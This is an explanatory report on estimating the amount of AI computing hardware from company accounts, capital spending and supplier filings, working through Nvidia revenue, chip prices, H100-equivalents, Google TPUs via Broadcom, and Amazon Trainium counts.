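# Estimating the scale of AI computing from company accounts, capital spending and supplier filings

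## What company accounts can reveal about AI computing

Analysts estimate the scale of AI computing (how many chips exist to train and run AI models, how powerful they are, and who can use them) mostly from financial documents, because AI developers rarely publish their chip counts or the size of their training runs. Most of the chips pass through publicly traded companies, which are legally required to report what they earn and spend. Nvidia, the largest seller, took in $102.3 billion from data-center chips and servers in the year to January 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. At a round $25,000 a chip, that comes to about 4 million chips. This calculation doesn't show the mix of cheap and expensive chips, who bought them, or when they began operating, which are harder to determine.

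An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-center GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference uses the finished model to answer users' requests. Both use the same sort of hardware, and developers can move chips between them.

Forecasters, policy analysts and investors all want these numbers. Forecasters treat computing power as one of the main inputs to AI progress. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a 2025 supplement to a scenario about the near future of AI, projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027. Policy analysts need the numbers because the United States restricts chip exports to China and some governments regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. In *The Compute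 Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) treat AI infrastructure as a source of national power and argue that democracies have limited time to pull ahead. Investors want to know which companies are buying which chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from the publishing arm of a venture capital firm, counts Nvidia chips by the company that operates them.

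These groups use one another's figures. Epoch AI takes many of its chip prices from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, and from analysts at the bank HSBC, so two published estimates may agree because they share an input.

### Who pays whom along the supply chain

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips and pay Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make the processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory dies for speed. TSMC joins the memory and processor in one package, a step called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), HBM is the most expensive component, and nearly all of the world's AI chips go through TSMC. The main exception is Huawei, which has relied on a separate manufacturing chain since US export controls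 restricted its access to TSMC.

The payments at this stage appear as revenue in the accounts that TSMC and the memory makers publish every quarter. These figures are awkward to use alone because the same factories also make chips for phones, cars and game consoles, so an analyst has to work out how much of the revenue comes from AI.

The next payment, from the buyer of a chip to its designer, is the best documented, at least for Nvidia. Nvidia's quarterly results split data-center revenue into compute (chips and servers) and networking (the cables and switches between them). Its executives add detail on the earnings call, held with investors and bank analysts after each set of results. For the quarter that ended in April 2025, they said Blackwell, then the newest generation of chip, made up "nearly 70%" of data-center compute revenue. Nvidia does not consistently give that much detail, and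 without such remarks nobody could convert its revenue into chip counts with much confidence.

Other chip designers are harder to track. Google does not disclose TPU volumes. It buys the chips from Broadcom, which does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC, so estimates rely on Broadcom's comments about its AI revenue. Amazon has disclosed a volume for one generation of Trainium. Cambricon, a Chinese designer, reports the units it made and sold across all its product lines in its audited annual report. Epoch AI has to combine outside analysts' estimates for Huawei.

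Many Nvidia chips go to server assemblers such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro, which build them into servers and sell the servers. An assembler's revenue includes the price of chips that Nvidia has already booked as revenue, so adding the two companies' revenues would count the same chips twice.

Most of the finished servers go to hyperscalers, the largest builders of data centers (here Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), or to neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips. Their purchases count as capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets. Capex is a large and reliable figure, but it is too broad because it includes land, buildings and power equipment as well as chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June 2026 that hyperscaler capex had quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Companies also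 issue guidance, which is their published forecasts of revenue or spending. Guidance is the only one of these documents that covers the future, and a company can miss or revise it.

At the end of the chain, the developer pays the cloud company. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so these payments are an expense for them and revenue for Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle or CoreWeave. The cloud companies rarely report revenue by customer, though some disclose their backlog, the contracted revenue they have not yet earned. A private developer need not publish accounts until it prepares to offer shares to the public, when it must file a prospectus containing several years of them. Until then, analysts depend on press reports and whatever the company chooses to release. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared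 with $433 million for all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab are part of the companies that own the chips, so outsiders see no payment for the computing they use.

Dates need care at every stage because companies choose when their fiscal years start and end. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so its "fiscal 2025", which closed on January 26, 2025, is almost entirely calendar 2024. Broadcom's starts around the beginning of November. To put companies on the same calendar, Epoch AI assumes that each one sells chips at a constant rate within a reporting period and reassigns the sales accordingly. This assumption is slightly wrong whenever sales are growing, as they nearly always have been.

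### Units, and a figure for the world

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures an amount of work and is the usual unit for the computing that went into training a model. It is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works.

Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count means little, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. The seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. The H20, which Nvidia slowed down to satisfy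 export rules for China, is about 0.15 times as fast, so a million equal about 150,000 H100e.

The ratings are specifications on paper. Real performance also depends on memory and the links between chips, and it can differ widely from the ratings. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page listed a finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. H100e is therefore a reasonable measure of the amount of hardware but a poorer measure of the useful work it does.

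On this scale, the AI chips sold up to the end of 2025 added up to about 20 million H100e, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The same group's January 2026 announcement, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, had put the total at more than 15 million. The two figures hardly conflict. The Nvidia data behind the earlier one stopped in October 2025, and Epoch AI's later estimate for the end of that September is about 16 million. With a stock growing this fast, a figure without a date is close to useless. (A further trap is that Epoch AI also counts roughly 20 million individual chips sold by late 2025. The match is a coincidence. Newer chips count for more than one H100e each and many older or smaller ones for much less.)

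The total for the end of 2026 will be far higher. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom alone shipped TPUs totalling 2 million H100e in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. In May, Epoch AI thought the growth in spending suggested a two- to threefold rise in capacity over the year, which would bring the total from 20 million to between 40 and 60 million H100e.

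### Five quantities that pass for one

The question "How much computing does Google have?" has at least four defensible answers, and people who want to know about Google's models often have a fifth in mind. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, from worldwide chip sales down to a single Google training run. The figure for Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

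| Quantity | What it counts | Estimate, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | Everything the makers have delivered, worldwide | About 20 million H100e |
| Chips owned | Google's share of those sales | About 5 million H100e |
| Chips running | The part of Google's share at work in data centers | About 4 million H100e |
| Chips used by one developer | The part that serves Google DeepMind | About 1.6 million H100e (90% interval 1.0 to 2.5 million) |
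| Computing spent on one training run | Total FLOP for one model | No public figure |

Each row needs an assumption that the row above it does not. To get from sales to ownership, analysts have to divide Nvidia's output among its customers, most of whom Nvidia does not name. They use capex, filings, industry estimates and sightings of large data centers, and Epoch AI assigns the rest to a category called "Other". The task is easier because ownership is concentrated in a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

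Estimating how many of the chips companies own are running requires guessing the deployment lag, the time between a chip's sale and its first use. About 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the lag is one quarter, but about 12 million if it is two. Satellite images and building permits provide a partial check from outside the accounts. By September 2026, the 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database covered an estimated 44% of world AI computing.

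Estimating an AI lab's computing from its parent company's total is even less reliable. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business. However, that half includes some inference for DeepMind's models, and the other half also runs systems such as those that rank and recommend content. OpenAI and Anthropic present the opposite problem, because they own almost none of the large amount of computing they use. Estimates also depend on what counts as a developer's computing. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on its own chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates that counting or excluding such computing changes a developer's total by 10 to 25%.

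A training run is an amount of work, so estimating its size requires the number of chips used, the days they ran, and the fraction of their rated speed that they reached. The size of a developer's chip fleet sets only a loose upper limit, because the fleet is also used for other work. OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between inference and research and development, by Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, and in 2024 most of its research computing went into experiments rather than the final training of models it released. A developer with 1 million H100e could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once.

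The uncertainties multiply when an analyst combines several estimates. For example, an analyst might know the number of chips sold to within a factor of 1.2 either way, one company's share to within 1.3, and the lab's portion of that share to within 1.5. If all three errors run in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3 × 1.5, or about 2.3. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined factor (from the square root of the summed squares of the logarithms) is about 1.7. Epoch AI does the equivalent by computer, drawing thousands of combinations of plausible inputs and reporting a 90% interval, the range that holds the middle 90% of the results. The interval can be only as reliable as the input ranges, which people choose by judgment.

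Epoch AI's published intervals mostly widen as this arithmetic suggests. The dataset behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that Nvidia sold between 676,000 and 930,000 H100 and H200 chips in the third quarter of 2024, so the top of the range is 1.4 times the bottom. The ratio is 2.5 for the computing that DeepMind used at the end of 2025, and 2.7 for Meta's lab. But it is under 1.8 for OpenAI and just under 1.3 for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, which is narrower than for the Nvidia chips. A good disclosure near the bottom of the chain narrows an estimate more than careful deduction from the top. OpenAI has published the electrical power of the data centers it rents, and SpaceXAI kept most of its chips in two well-studied sites in Memphis.

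Developers mostly don't disclose how much computing went into training each of their models. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data has asked them to, pointing out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026) that they already know the figures and could publish them right away.

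## Counting Nvidia's chips from its revenue

The estimate of about 4 million Nvidia chips for fiscal 2025 assumed a single price of $25,000, but Nvidia sold several kinds of chip that year at very different prices. It charged around $12,000 for each H20 it sold to China and roughly three times as much for the first Blackwell chips. Epoch AI has published a method that handles this in six steps:

1. Take Nvidia's data-center revenue for the period.
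2. Subtract networking, which leaves compute revenue.
3. Subtract software and cloud income, which leaves hardware.
4. Split the hardware revenue among chip generations, mostly using executives' remarks on earnings calls.
5. Divide each generation's revenue by its average selling price.
6. Carry the uncertainty in these inputs through to the count by random sampling.

### Removing what isn't a chip

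Nvidia's data-center revenue, which excludes gaming cards and chips for cars, was about $115 billion in fiscal 2025. About $13 billion of that came from networking and $102.3 billion from compute. Compute revenue also includes software and income from Nvidia's own cloud service. Those brought in about $2 billion in 2024, so Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95 to 99% of compute revenue. The midpoint, 97%, gives $99.2 billion of hardware revenue. Excluding the cloud income doesn't leave chips out of the count, because Nvidia mostly runs that service on chips it has sold to other companies and rented back.

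The split of revenue by chip generation depends on how much Nvidia's executives disclosed in a given quarter. They said Blackwell brought in $11 billion in its first big quarter, which ended in January 2025. Two years earlier, when the H100 was replacing the A100, they had said only that H100 revenue was "much higher than A100". An analyst could reasonably take that to mean 60% of sales or 85%.

Epoch AI estimates the H20's share of revenue from China's share of Nvidia's revenue, about 13%. The following quarter supports this estimate, because H20 sales of $4.6 billion were again about 13% of compute revenue. Epoch AI assigns the remaining revenue to Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and its 2024 update, the H200.

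Hopper's share is the remainder, so any error in the other shares carries into the Hopper count. The count also includes sales of the L40, a cheaper data-center chip, because Epoch AI rounds its share down to zero for lack of information. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. At the 2023 Hopper price of about $31,000, treating that revenue as Hopper sales would overstate the number of H100s by 65,000 to 100,000.

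### What a chip sells for

Nvidia's last flagship AI product with a public list price may have been the DGX A100, an eight-chip server launched in 2020 at $199,000. Since then, analysts have had to rely on press reports, bank research and SemiAnalysis for prices. Epoch AI's estimated price ranges are below, with the main evidence for each. GB200 and GB300 are systems that combine Nvidia's own CPUs with Blackwell chips, the B200 and the later B300.

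| Chip | Price range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 | Press and SemiAnalysis reports of about $10,000 a card |
| H800 (H100 variant for China) | $25,000–35,000 | Eight-chip servers at about $280,000, close to the H100 server price |
| H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | SemiAnalysis: $24,000 for the chip, $34,000 with its share of the server |
| H100 and H200, 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | Reports of $20,000–25,000 late in the year, adjusted upward |
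| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | SemiAnalysis: whole servers at under $24,000 per chip for hyperscalers |
| H20, 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | Press reports of $12,000–15,000 |
| GB200, per chip | $33,000–42,000 | Prices of whole racks, less networking |
| GB300, per chip | $38,000–49,000 | GB200 range plus 10–20% |

The price evidence is best for Hopper, but the sources still disagree. In March 2024, CNBC reported that analysts generally estimated the H100's price at $25,000 to $40,000, without saying whether that was the price of the chip alone or a per-chip share of a server's price. Six months later, SemiAnalysis told the Financial Times that Nvidia was selling H100s for $20,000 to $23,000 after recent price cuts. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave round figures that imply an average of $25,000.

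Epoch AI deliberately set its range for 2024 above the SemiAnalysis figure. One reason is the H200, which has 61 gigabytes more memory than the H100. At $10 to $20 a gigabyte, the extra memory adds about $1,000 to the cost of making the chip. Nvidia's gross margin (the share of the price left after production costs) was about 75%, so its prices were about four times its production costs, and the H200 probably sold for about $4,000 more than the H100. Nobody outside Nvidia knows how many Hopper chips were H200s.

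The other reason is that Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers. These servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and power supplies, and most of the sale price counts as compute revenue, so dividing that revenue by the price of a bare chip gives too many chips. When Dell or Supermicro builds the server, Nvidia receives only the price of the chips and any other parts it supplies. The method therefore requires Nvidia's compute revenue per chip shipped, which lies between the price of a bare chip and that of a full server.

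The gap between Nvidia's data-center revenue and its AI chip sales seems to have been small for the H100. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that chips made up $195,000 of the price of a $270,000 server, leaving 28% for other parts. One article from that year put Nvidia-built H100 servers at 20% of the company's data-center revenue. Multiplying the two percentages gives a little under 6% of revenue for parts other than AI chips, and some of that would have counted as networking anyway. Nvidia's fiscal 2026 annual report also lists distributors and server manufacturers among its direct customers. However, the 20% figure comes from one article about one year. Epoch AI widens its price ranges to account for the gap.

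Blackwell makes the problem harder because most buyers get the chips in an NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell chips, 36 CPUs and the networking that connects them. SemiAnalysis puts the price of the GB200 version at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip. HSBC estimates $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Part of either price counts as networking revenue. Networking was 18% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter Epoch AI looked at. Epoch AI treats that as a rough upper limit on networking's share of the rack's price, since Nvidia also sells switches that sit outside the rack.

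Taking 18% off the SemiAnalysis figures leaves about $36,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI reaches a similar range of $35,000 to $40,000, then widens it to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled". The same deduction from HSBC's figure leaves less than $30,000, below even the wider range. An analyst who trusts HSBC over SemiAnalysis will therefore count over a quarter more Blackwell chips from the same revenue. Nvidia's own Blackwell total through October 2025 was higher than Epoch AI's, which is some reason to favor HSBC's lower figure.

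### The count for fiscal 2025

The table divides the $99.2 billion of hardware revenue by the geometric mean of each price range, which is the square root of the product of its lowest and highest prices.

| Chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $12,200 | 1.06 million |
| Blackwell | $11.0 billion | $37,200 | 0.30 million |
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $28,200 | 2.67 million |
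| Total | $99.2 billion | $24,700 | 4.02 million |

The total matches the crude estimate almost exactly, but only because the cheap H20s happened to pull the average price down to about $25,000. None of the three products averaged that price. The breakdown matters much more when an analyst converts chips into computing power. H20s were about a quarter of the chips, but at 0.15 H100e each they added only about 160,000 H100e, compared with 2.7 million from the Hopper chips sold elsewhere.

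Reuters reported in February 2025 that analysts put H20 shipments at about 1 million in 2024, for over $12 billion. The report gives the H20 row some support, but it isn't a fully independent check because Epoch AI also used it to set the price range.

If the true Hopper price was 15% higher than $28,200, the count falls 13%, from 2.67 million to 2.32 million, and if it was 15% lower, the count rises 18%, to 3.14 million. The changes are unequal because the count is revenue divided by price. Moving all the prices together by 15% in either direction gives a total of 3.5 to 4.7 million chips.

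Mistakes in the product mix can move the chip count and the computing power in opposite directions. If the H20's share of hardware revenue was 16%, not 13%, the extra $3 billion would add 244,000 H20s to the estimate and remove 106,000 Hoppers. The number of chips would rise by 138,000, while the computing power would fall by about 69,000 H100e.

Prices account for most of the spread in the estimated chip count when the hardware share, product mix and prices are all varied by random sampling. With everything else fixed, the estimate is 3.01 million chips at a Hopper price of $25,000 and 2.35 million at $32,000. Varying the hardware share as well hardly widens that range.

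The analyst also has to decide whether price errors are correlated across quarters. If the simulation draws a new price for each quarter, high draws in some quarters offset low draws in others. For a year of four equal quarters, the resulting range is about half as wide as it would be with a single draw for the whole year. This is reasonable if the errors are unrelated. But if the analyst has misjudged how many whole servers Nvidia sells, the estimate is off in the same direction every quarter, and the narrower range makes it look more precise than it is.

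### The quarter reported in November 2026

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia announced data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months that ended on October 25, nearly as much as in all of fiscal 2025. Estimating the number of chips sold is harder for this quarter than for fiscal 2025, and the first difficulty is subtracting networking revenue.

In the quarter that ended in April 2026, Nvidia's revenue tables began dividing data-center revenue by type of customer. The two groups are "Hyperscale", meaning the public clouds and largest consumer internet companies, and "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise", meaning everyone else. Neither that quarter's table nor the next one has lines for compute and networking. For the latest quarter, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, lists $60.1 billion from the first group and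 $47.5 billion from the second. Nvidia's longer quarterly reports to the US securities regulator may still separate compute from networking, so an analyst would need to check them.

The customer split helps show who owns the chips, but Nvidia has already changed its groupings once. Between the first table and the next, it moved an unnamed company from the second group into Hyperscale and revised the past figures to match. This raised Hyperscale revenue for the quarter to April 2026 from $37.9 billion to $43.1 billion. Comparing the July quarter's $48.7 billion with the old figure would give growth of 29% instead of the correct 13%. Total data-center revenue didn't change, so the move doesn't affect chip counts.

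There is no current figure for networking revenue, so the best substitute is its recent share of data-center revenue. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* gives networking revenue of $8.19 billion for the quarter to October 2025, which was 16% of the $51.2 billion in data-center revenue reported by Nvidia (2025). SiliconANGLE (2026) gives $10.98 billion for the next quarter, or just under 18%. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, chief financial officer Colette Kress gave only a growth rate for networking, 18% over the previous quarter. Total data-center revenue grew at the same rate, so networking's share was at least steady over those three months. If it was still about 18% in the latest quarter, compute revenue was about $88 billion.

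The allowance for software and cloud income now also has to cover other sources of revenue. Nvidia has begun selling its new Vera CPU on its own, and revenue from the older Grace CPU passed $5 billion over the twelve months before the August call. Another new product is a system built around Groq's processors, which are AI chips but not GPUs, so an analyst has to decide whether to count them separately. Nvidia is also starting to take a share of some neoclouds' rental income in addition to the hardware price, and Kress expects this to bring in billions of dollars over time. With these additions, 95% is probably a safer assumption for the GPU share than 97%.

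#### What a Rubin chip costs

Rubin is the generation after Blackwell, and Nvidia sells it mainly in the Vera Rubin NVL72, again a rack of 72 GPUs. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that the new system brought in $20 billion of revenue in its first quarter. That is 19% of data-center revenue, close to the 20% that Kress had forecast. But Blackwood (2026) points out in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average system price.

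On the August call, Kress put Nvidia's "revenue opportunity" at about $40 billion per gigawatt of data-center capacity with Vera Rubin, compared with $25 billion for Blackwell and $18 billion for Hopper. She also said that a planned 4.25-gigawatt site for OpenAI could hold about 1.5 million Nvidia GPUs. That is about 353,000 GPUs per gigawatt, so $40 billion per gigawatt gives a rough ceiling of $113,000 in revenue per GPU.

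As a check, the same calculation for Blackwell gives a price per GPU well above the other evidence. Revenue of $25 billion per gigawatt, divided by 353,000 GPUs, is $71,000 per GPU. HSBC and SemiAnalysis put the GB200 rack at $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU, and Apple reportedly paid $51,000 to $55,000 per GPU for the newer GB300. One likely reason for the gap is that the revenue per gigawatt includes networking between racks and other equipment that not every customer buys. Another is that Blackwell chips probably draw less power than Rubin chips, so a gigawatt would hold more of them.

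The true price of a Rubin GPU is thus probably between $49,000, the top of Epoch AI's range for the GB300, and $113,000. At the higher price, $20 billion of revenue corresponds to about 177,000 GPUs. The lower price excludes networking, so it applies to only about $16.4 billion of that revenue, which gives about 335,000 GPUs. The second count is nearly twice the first, which matters because Rubin will soon make up most of Nvidia's sales.

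#### A rough total

Blackwell still accounts for most of the chips in this quarter. Removing Rubin's $20 billion from the total leaves $87.6 billion. Subtracting 18% for networking and then 5% for other products leaves about $68 billion. Hopper shipments to China were below 1% of data-center revenue in the previous quarter, so this estimate excludes them. If nearly all the Blackwell chips were in GB300 systems, at Epoch AI's 2025 prices of $38,000 to $49,000 per chip, Nvidia sold between 1.4 and 1.8 million of them.

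Adding Rubin gives roughly 1.6 to 2.1 million chips for the quarter, compared with 4 million for all of fiscal 2025. The range should probably be wider, because it doesn't allow for error in the networking share. A share of 22% would lower the Blackwell count by about 5%. The prices are also a year old. Nvidia has paid much more for memory in 2026, and it isn't clear how much of the increase it had passed on to customers by October.

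Nvidia will soon pass some of its higher costs on to customers. Kress said in August that price increases would take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, which starts around the beginning of February 2027. An analyst who keeps using the old prices after that will overcount the chips. Analysts who estimate prices from production costs will also have to update the margin they assume, because Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 75% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter to January. A chip that costs $10,000 to make would sell for $40,000 at the old margin but only about $35,000 at the new one, so an analyst has to know both how far costs have risen and how much of the rise Nvidia is absorbing.

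Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for that quarter, a rise of 12%, but secwatch.observer notes that the quarter includes an extra week. If the revenue is spread evenly over the fourteen weeks, a normal thirteen-week quarter would bring in about $121 billion, a rise of about 4%.

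## Counting Google, Amazon, AMD and Chinese chips

Nvidia ships only about two thirds of the world's new AI computing power. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, it shipped 2.96 million H100e in the fourth quarter of 2025, compared with 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. None of those four regularly publishes its AI chip sales. Google and Amazon have mostly kept their chips in their own data centers and rented out the computing, so they had no outside sale to report for most of those chips.

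### What Google spends on TPUs

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates what Google pays Broadcom for TPUs by taking Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue, which was almost exactly $20 billion in fiscal 2025, and subtracting networking. Broadcom's executives said custom AI chips were about 65% of the total, or $13 billion. Google's share of that was around 90%, which gives about $12 billion.

The 90% is an outside estimate, because Broadcom doesn't publish revenue by customer. For 2024, a disclosure by Meta allows a better estimate. Broadcom's custom-chip revenue that year was $8 billion to $8.5 billion, and its other main customer was Meta. Meta had to disclose that it paid Broadcom about $987 million, because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Subtracting that leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. Google's capex rose about 75% in 2025, and if its TPU spending rose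 at the same rate, it reached $12 billion to $13 billion. Other analysts estimate $11 billion to $13 billion, so the total is fairly well established, though the price per chip is much less certain.

### Pricing a chip from its production cost

Epoch AI estimates what each TPU costs Broadcom to make, then adds Broadcom's margin. The cost has four parts:

- The processor (or logic) die. Its cost depends on the price of a silicon wafer, the size of the die and the share of dies that work.
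- High-bandwidth memory, at so many dollars per gigabyte.
- Advanced packaging, estimated from TSMC's packaging revenue and capacity.
- Power delivery, the circuit board, assembly and testing.

The price is the cost divided by one minus the gross margin. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 / 0.4, or $2,500. At 50% it sells for $2,000, and at 65% for about $2,860. Epoch AI considers margins from 50% to 65% plausible. Tan said in early 2024 that custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall 75%, but executives described them as lower in 2025, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. Tan firmly rejected a suggestion of 45 to 50% on an earnings call in early 2026.

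For the seventh-generation TPU, or v7, Epoch AI estimates a cost of $4,600 to $5,500 and a price of $9,800 to $14,700, with a median of $12,000. The Information reported $12,000, and one analyst estimated $13,000. But a semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000, though its prices for three earlier TPUs closely match Epoch AI's. Using the $8,000 price would raise the count of v7 chips by half.

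### Which TPUs Google bought

The mix of versions matters more for TPUs than for most chips, because price and speed vary so much between versions. The table shows what $12 billion would buy if Google spent it all on one version, using Epoch AI's median prices and the speed ratings in its chip dataset.

| TPU version | Price | Chips | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $2,700 | 4.4 million | 0.9 million H100e |
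| v5p | $6,000 | 2.0 million | 0.9 million H100e |
| v6e | $4,100 | 2.9 million | 2.7 million H100e |
| v7 | $12,000 | 1.0 million | 2.3 million H100e |

A dollar spent on the v6e buys about three times as much rated computing power as a dollar spent on the v5e or v5p. If an analyst moves $1.2 billion of the 2025 spending from v5p to v6e, the estimate includes 200,000 fewer v5p chips and 293,000 more v6e chips. The total rises by only 93,000 chips, but computing power rises by about 179,000 H100e.

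Google publishes almost nothing about its mix of TPU versions, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with TPU experts, who have said that production tends to switch quickly from one version to the next, whereas Nvidia's generations overlap for several quarters. According to its *Changelog* (2026), Epoch AI revised its model in January 2026 to assume faster switches and slightly lower Broadcom margins. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their estimated computing power by 36%.

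### TPUs in 2026

The Broadcom method is harder to apply in 2026 because Google is no longer Broadcom's only major customer. Broadcom (2026) reported AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion for the three months to August 2. Three quarters earlier, the figure was $6.5 billion, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*. Tan said on the earnings call that custom chips made up 73% of the August quarter's total, according to StatementDog's transcript, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. That is $12.2 billion, nearly as much as custom chips brought in during all of fiscal 2025.

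Broadcom now has six custom-chip customers. That quarter it delivered many v7 TPUs to Anthropic as well as Google, and it began shipping Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom chip. An analyst counting TPUs from Broadcom's revenue has to subtract the revenue from OpenAI's chip and any other non-TPU designs, and also Anthropic's if the count is only of TPUs that Google bought. Broadcom's revenue also leaves out the TPU 8t, a version of the eighth generation that Google is developing with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer. Tan said that Broadcom's version, the 8i, had started shipping first.

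Epoch AI's estimate that Broadcom shipped TPUs totalling 2 million H100e that quarter is consistent with Broadcom's custom-chip revenue. If each v7 chip equals 2.3 H100e, the estimate implies about 870,000 v7 chips. At $12,000 each, they would cost $10.4 billion, or about 86% of that revenue. This is a weak check, because it ignores the newer 8i and Epoch AI may have derived its estimate from the same revenue.

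Broadcom forecast $58 billion of AI revenue for fiscal 2026, which ended on November 1. If the ratio of TPU computing power to revenue stayed the same all year, Broadcom shipped about 7 million H100e of TPUs. The real figure could be lower if OpenAI and Meta accounted for a growing share of the revenue, or if the extra memory in newer TPUs raised their price faster than their speed.

Analysts also have to be careful with the margin. On the September call, Broadcom's chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, first gave the semiconductor division's gross margin as 76%, then corrected it to 67%. Her other figures support the correction, since operating expenses (6% of the division's revenue) and operating profit (61%) add up to 67%. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for about $15,000 at a 67% margin, but for almost $21,000 at 76%. Even 67% may be too high for TPUs, because the division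 also sells networking chips, and Thuener said the growing share of custom chips was reducing the company's overall margin.

Google has also started selling complete TPU systems for use in other companies' data centers. Deliveries began in the second quarter of 2026, but Alphabet expects to recognize most of the revenue in 2027, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*. Dividing that revenue by the price Google pays Broadcom would more than double the chip count, and many of the chips would already have appeared in Broadcom's revenue. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* quotes a Morgan Stanley forecast that Google will sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPU systems in 2027 for $84 billion, or about $26 billion per gigawatt. On Broadcom's call, an analyst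 from the research firm Bernstein calculated that Broadcom's forecasts imply only $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt.

### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon has no supplier whose revenue closely follows its chip purchases, as Broadcom's follows Google's. It bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs and does much of the work on Trainium there. It also uses two outside design firms, Marvell and Alchip, but SemiAnalysis reports that they earn far less from Trainium than Broadcom earns from TPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates that each Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, much less than an H100. That price is of little use for counting chips, because there is no published figure for Amazon's total spending on them.

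Epoch AI's estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 total starts with two large campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, as part of Project Rainier. From satellite images and Amazon's statements, Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus held about 714,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025 and the Mississippi campus about 320,000. Scaling up to Amazon's total requires guessing the campuses' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips (70 to 85%) and Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips (60 to 90%). The middle of each range gives 1.034 million / (0.775 × 0.75), or about 1.8 million. The low ends give 2.5 million and the high ends 1.35 million, before allowing for any error in the campus counts. Epoch AI's full simulation gives 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million.

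Amazon resolved most of the uncertainty in February 2026 by announcing that it had "1.4 million chips landed". Epoch AI now uses that figure instead of the 2.5 million that You, Somala and Edelman (2025) estimated in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*. "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the figure probably describes early February, not the end of December. These two uncertainties would shift the count in opposite directions, and Epoch AI suggests allowing about 10% either way. Each chip is equivalent to about two thirds of an H100, so the total is roughly 940,000 H100e.

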